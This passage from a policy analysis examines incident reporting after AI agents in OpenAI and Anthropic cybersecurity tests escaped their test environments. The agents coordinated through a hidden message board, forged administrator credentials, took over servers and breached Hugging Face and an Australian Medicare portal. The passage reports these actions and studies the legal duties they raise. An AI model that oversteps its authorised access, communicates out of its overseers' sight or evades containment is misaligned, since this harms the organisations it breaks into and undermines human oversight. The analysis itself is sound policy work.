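- In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should have had no access.
- On 27 June, an alert led staff to a cybersecurity test whose agents were exchanging messages and moving through the internal network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
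- On 5 July, another alert revealed that agents had taken control of an internal software server. OpenAI took the server offline, repaired the weakness and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.
- On 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July alert did not understand the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The FAA had a similar problem with the 737 MAX, when its flight-test staff knew about a change that its certification engineers did not know about.

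A duty to report near misses might therefore have helped more than a faster deadline for reporting breaches. An agency told of the June alert would have had two weeks' warning. It might not have acted, since OpenAI's own staff saw the same evidence and let the test continue. But an outsider with no interest in finishing the test might have asked why it was still running.

### Incidents the victims had not noticed

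Hugging Face detected its intruder and announced the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. The other victims had not noticed the breaches. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia would investigate why its systems had missed the breach, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected theirs either.

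This is some evidence that developers will report incidents they could have concealed, even when a firm weighing only the money would have kept quiet. In the inequality c < pF, the chance of discovery, p, looked low in both cases. The penalty, F, was zero in Australia, where Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* says the decision to disclose was entirely the companies' own.

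As with OpenAI's candour about Astra, the timing weakens the evidence, because outsiders were already watching and employees were talking. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that OpenAI had confirmed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees had accused executives. The email to Australia went out within days of that report, which may be a coincidence, but OpenAI had just seen what happened when somebody else broke the news.

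The July disclosures also led to the discovery of older incidents. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI's own review, which found the Medicare breach, followed the attack it had announced. If OpenAI had reported to an agency in confidence, Anthropic might not have known to look. An agency that receives confidential notices would need to warn other developers about the kind of failure involved, even if it did not name the company.

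### The email to Canberra

Some of the delay in Australia happened after OpenAI had given notice. At 2.42am on 10 September, the company emailed an address for members of the public to report security flaws. It said that an OpenAI model had found a way to run instructions on the server and that there was no evidence of access to patient records, and it offered a briefing.

Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare portal, found the email in a daily inbox check almost 36 hours after it arrived. It confirmed the flaw on 15 September and reported the breach that day to the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-intelligence agency, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

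Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Albanese announced the breach two days later. KBIA's report dates the breach to July, but it happened in June.

Australia's prime minister complained about how OpenAI had given notice as well as the delay, and he had good reason. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that his deputy, Richard Marles, had met Altman about a week before the email. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach weeks earlier, although Altman may not have known about it. Since the company could arrange a meeting with the deputy prime minister, it could presumably have notified the government more directly than by emailing a public inbox.

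Still, the Australian government had never told AI developers where to send such a report. A notification duty needs a named recipient, as California's has, and someone available to read the reports and pass them on. Albanese said national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would prescribe a proper way to notify the government.

### Would existing laws have required a report?

The table covers the three sets of rules that could most plausibly have applied. The European and Californian rules were already in force. New York's law starts in January 2027, but the table treats it as if it had started a year earlier. The dates show when a report would have been due if the incident qualified. The limit is five days for serious cybersecurity breaches under the European Code of Practice, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

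| | EU (to the AI Office) | California (to the Office of Emergency Services) | New York (to the Department of Financial Services) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare portal | Probably not reportable (17 August) | Not reportable (27 August) | Not reportable (15 August) |
| Hugging Face | Probably reportable (25 July) | Arguable (4 August) | Arguable (23 July) |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Uncertain (29 July) | Probably not reportable (8 August) | Probably not reportable (27 July) |

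#### Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face is the incident most likely to count as a serious incident under European law. Agents ran commands on 41 of its servers, obtained passwords and keys for its production systems, and copied four private code repositories. An unreleased model did most of this, but OpenAI says that agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model, copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The released model's involvement makes it harder for OpenAI to rely on the disputed exemption for internal tests. European officials later said that OpenAI had told them before its public announcement on 21 July, which would have met the five-day limit.

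Because nobody was killed or injured, the attack would have to count under California's law as a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls. The agents did forge administrator credentials inside OpenAI's own systems, and although the test was meant to elicit hacking, it was hardly meant to elicit an attack on OpenAI itself. The company would also have to accept that the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Its blog post called the attack a "warning shot", which suggests that it does, but a lawyer could argue that this phrase is not an admission that the statutory test was met. New York's law would probably raise the same difficulty.

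The deadlines also depend on the date of discovery. If a court decided that OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident when its staff investigated the alert on 27 June, the Californian report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. New York's would have been due on 30 June, eleven days before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI would reply that in June its staff had only seen agents misusing an internal server, which did not meet the definition of a reportable incident.

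#### Anthropic's tests

In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, malicious code published by a model ran on 15 outside systems. Whether either incident caused "serious" harm under the European rules depends on facts Anthropic has not published, such as whether the rows contained personal data. Anthropic has not named the organisations, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them is in Europe. Two of the three models were commercial, but the exemption for tests before release might still apply.

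Anthropic told the European Commission before its public announcement on 30 July, according to the same officials. If the five-day limit applied, the company was at most about a day late.

The state laws are easier to apply. The models hurt nobody, and Anthropic says they mostly believed the real systems were part of a simulation. One model continued its attack after recognising that its target was real, but this did not deceive anyone at Anthropic.

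#### The Medicare portal

Probably none of the three laws would have required a report of the Medicare breach, the only case in which a government complained that it was told too late. Nobody was hurt, the exposed information was aggregate statistics and internal file names, and the agent bypassed the Australian government's controls, not OpenAI's. Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI could also have invoked the European exemption because the agent was internal.

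Even if the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have reported it to an office in Brussels, California or New York. The Australian government would have learned of it only if that office passed the report on. These laws require developers to report to the government that regulates them, even if their agents have entered another government's computers.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI has promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and much more monitoring of its agents' written reasoning. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI used its knowledge of this attack to improve the monitors in its investigation. If the current system includes those improvements, the estimate is a weaker guide to how soon OpenAI would notice a different kind of misbehaviour.

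OpenAI is also writing a protocol that specifies which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. These rules directly address what went wrong in May and June. The protocol is vaguer about notifying outsiders. OpenAI promises to coordinate notices to affected parties "where appropriate", and its published outline of the protocol does not mention governments.

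In September OpenAI announced a separate framework for investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation. It also apologised to Australia and said it would set up a task force there to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that week.

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first evidence of a problem. It has promised to monitor test records continuously and vet its test-environment suppliers more rigorously. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) adds that the company temporarily halted some training and reorganised to prevent further incidents. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false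 information about their surroundings. That distinction matters for research, but the companies whose systems the models entered would have needed prompt notice in either case.

### Outside investigations

On 26 August, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack, examining how hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had cooperated through a hidden message board. OpenAI had asked them to consider only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period includes the attack but leaves out the warnings in May and June, and the days when OpenAI worked out what had happened and told Hugging Face. They could therefore explain the agents' behaviour in detail, but their remit did not cover whether OpenAI should have noticed or disclosed it sooner. On those questions, the public has only OpenAI's own report, in which the company concedes that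 some early signals could have led to a faster response.

When Anthropic disclosed its incidents, it was discussing a broader review by METR. In that review, METR would see the records of all the runs involved and have some access to the models.

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, US Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents, as The National (2026) reported. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive and unfair business practices, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The FTC and Senate committees can both compel companies to produce documents, so they could find out when executives learned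 of an incident. The companies' own timelines are often vague about this.

Australia's main response was a rapid review by several government bodies, including the Australian Signals Directorate and Services Australia, whose own handling of the email was at issue. On 10 November Albanese accepted all of the review's 18 recommendations, but the government did not publish the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The public learned more about the unread email and the nine-day delay two weeks later, because Senator Fatima Payman had requested the documents.

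OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty. In September Albanese had said the government would examine possible criminal charges, but the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Australia's proposed reporting law

Albanese's government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, with a new regulator that can test models and impose penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report break-ins by their agents. The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, although several news reports describe it as settled. The reporting deadline is also undecided.

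The recommended trigger is more promising than the American ones. It would cover "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" even if nobody was hurt, so it would have applied to the Medicare breach. It could also have applied to the misbehaviour that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June, if the law covered a test in another country. But agents often break small rules while trying to finish a task, so a trigger this broad could overwhelm the regulator with minor reports. The law would need to distinguish an agent that looks up an answer it should have worked out from one that breaks into a server to find it.

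The review also proposed options for a new offence of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm. A company could be liable if a model it developed caused harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Unlike a reporting deadline, the offence would give developers a reason to watch their agents more closely, so it might shorten the 54 days as well as the 29. But it could also make reporting riskier for a company, since its notice might become the first evidence against it. The government expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, but this protection will be much less useful if it does not cover the new offence.
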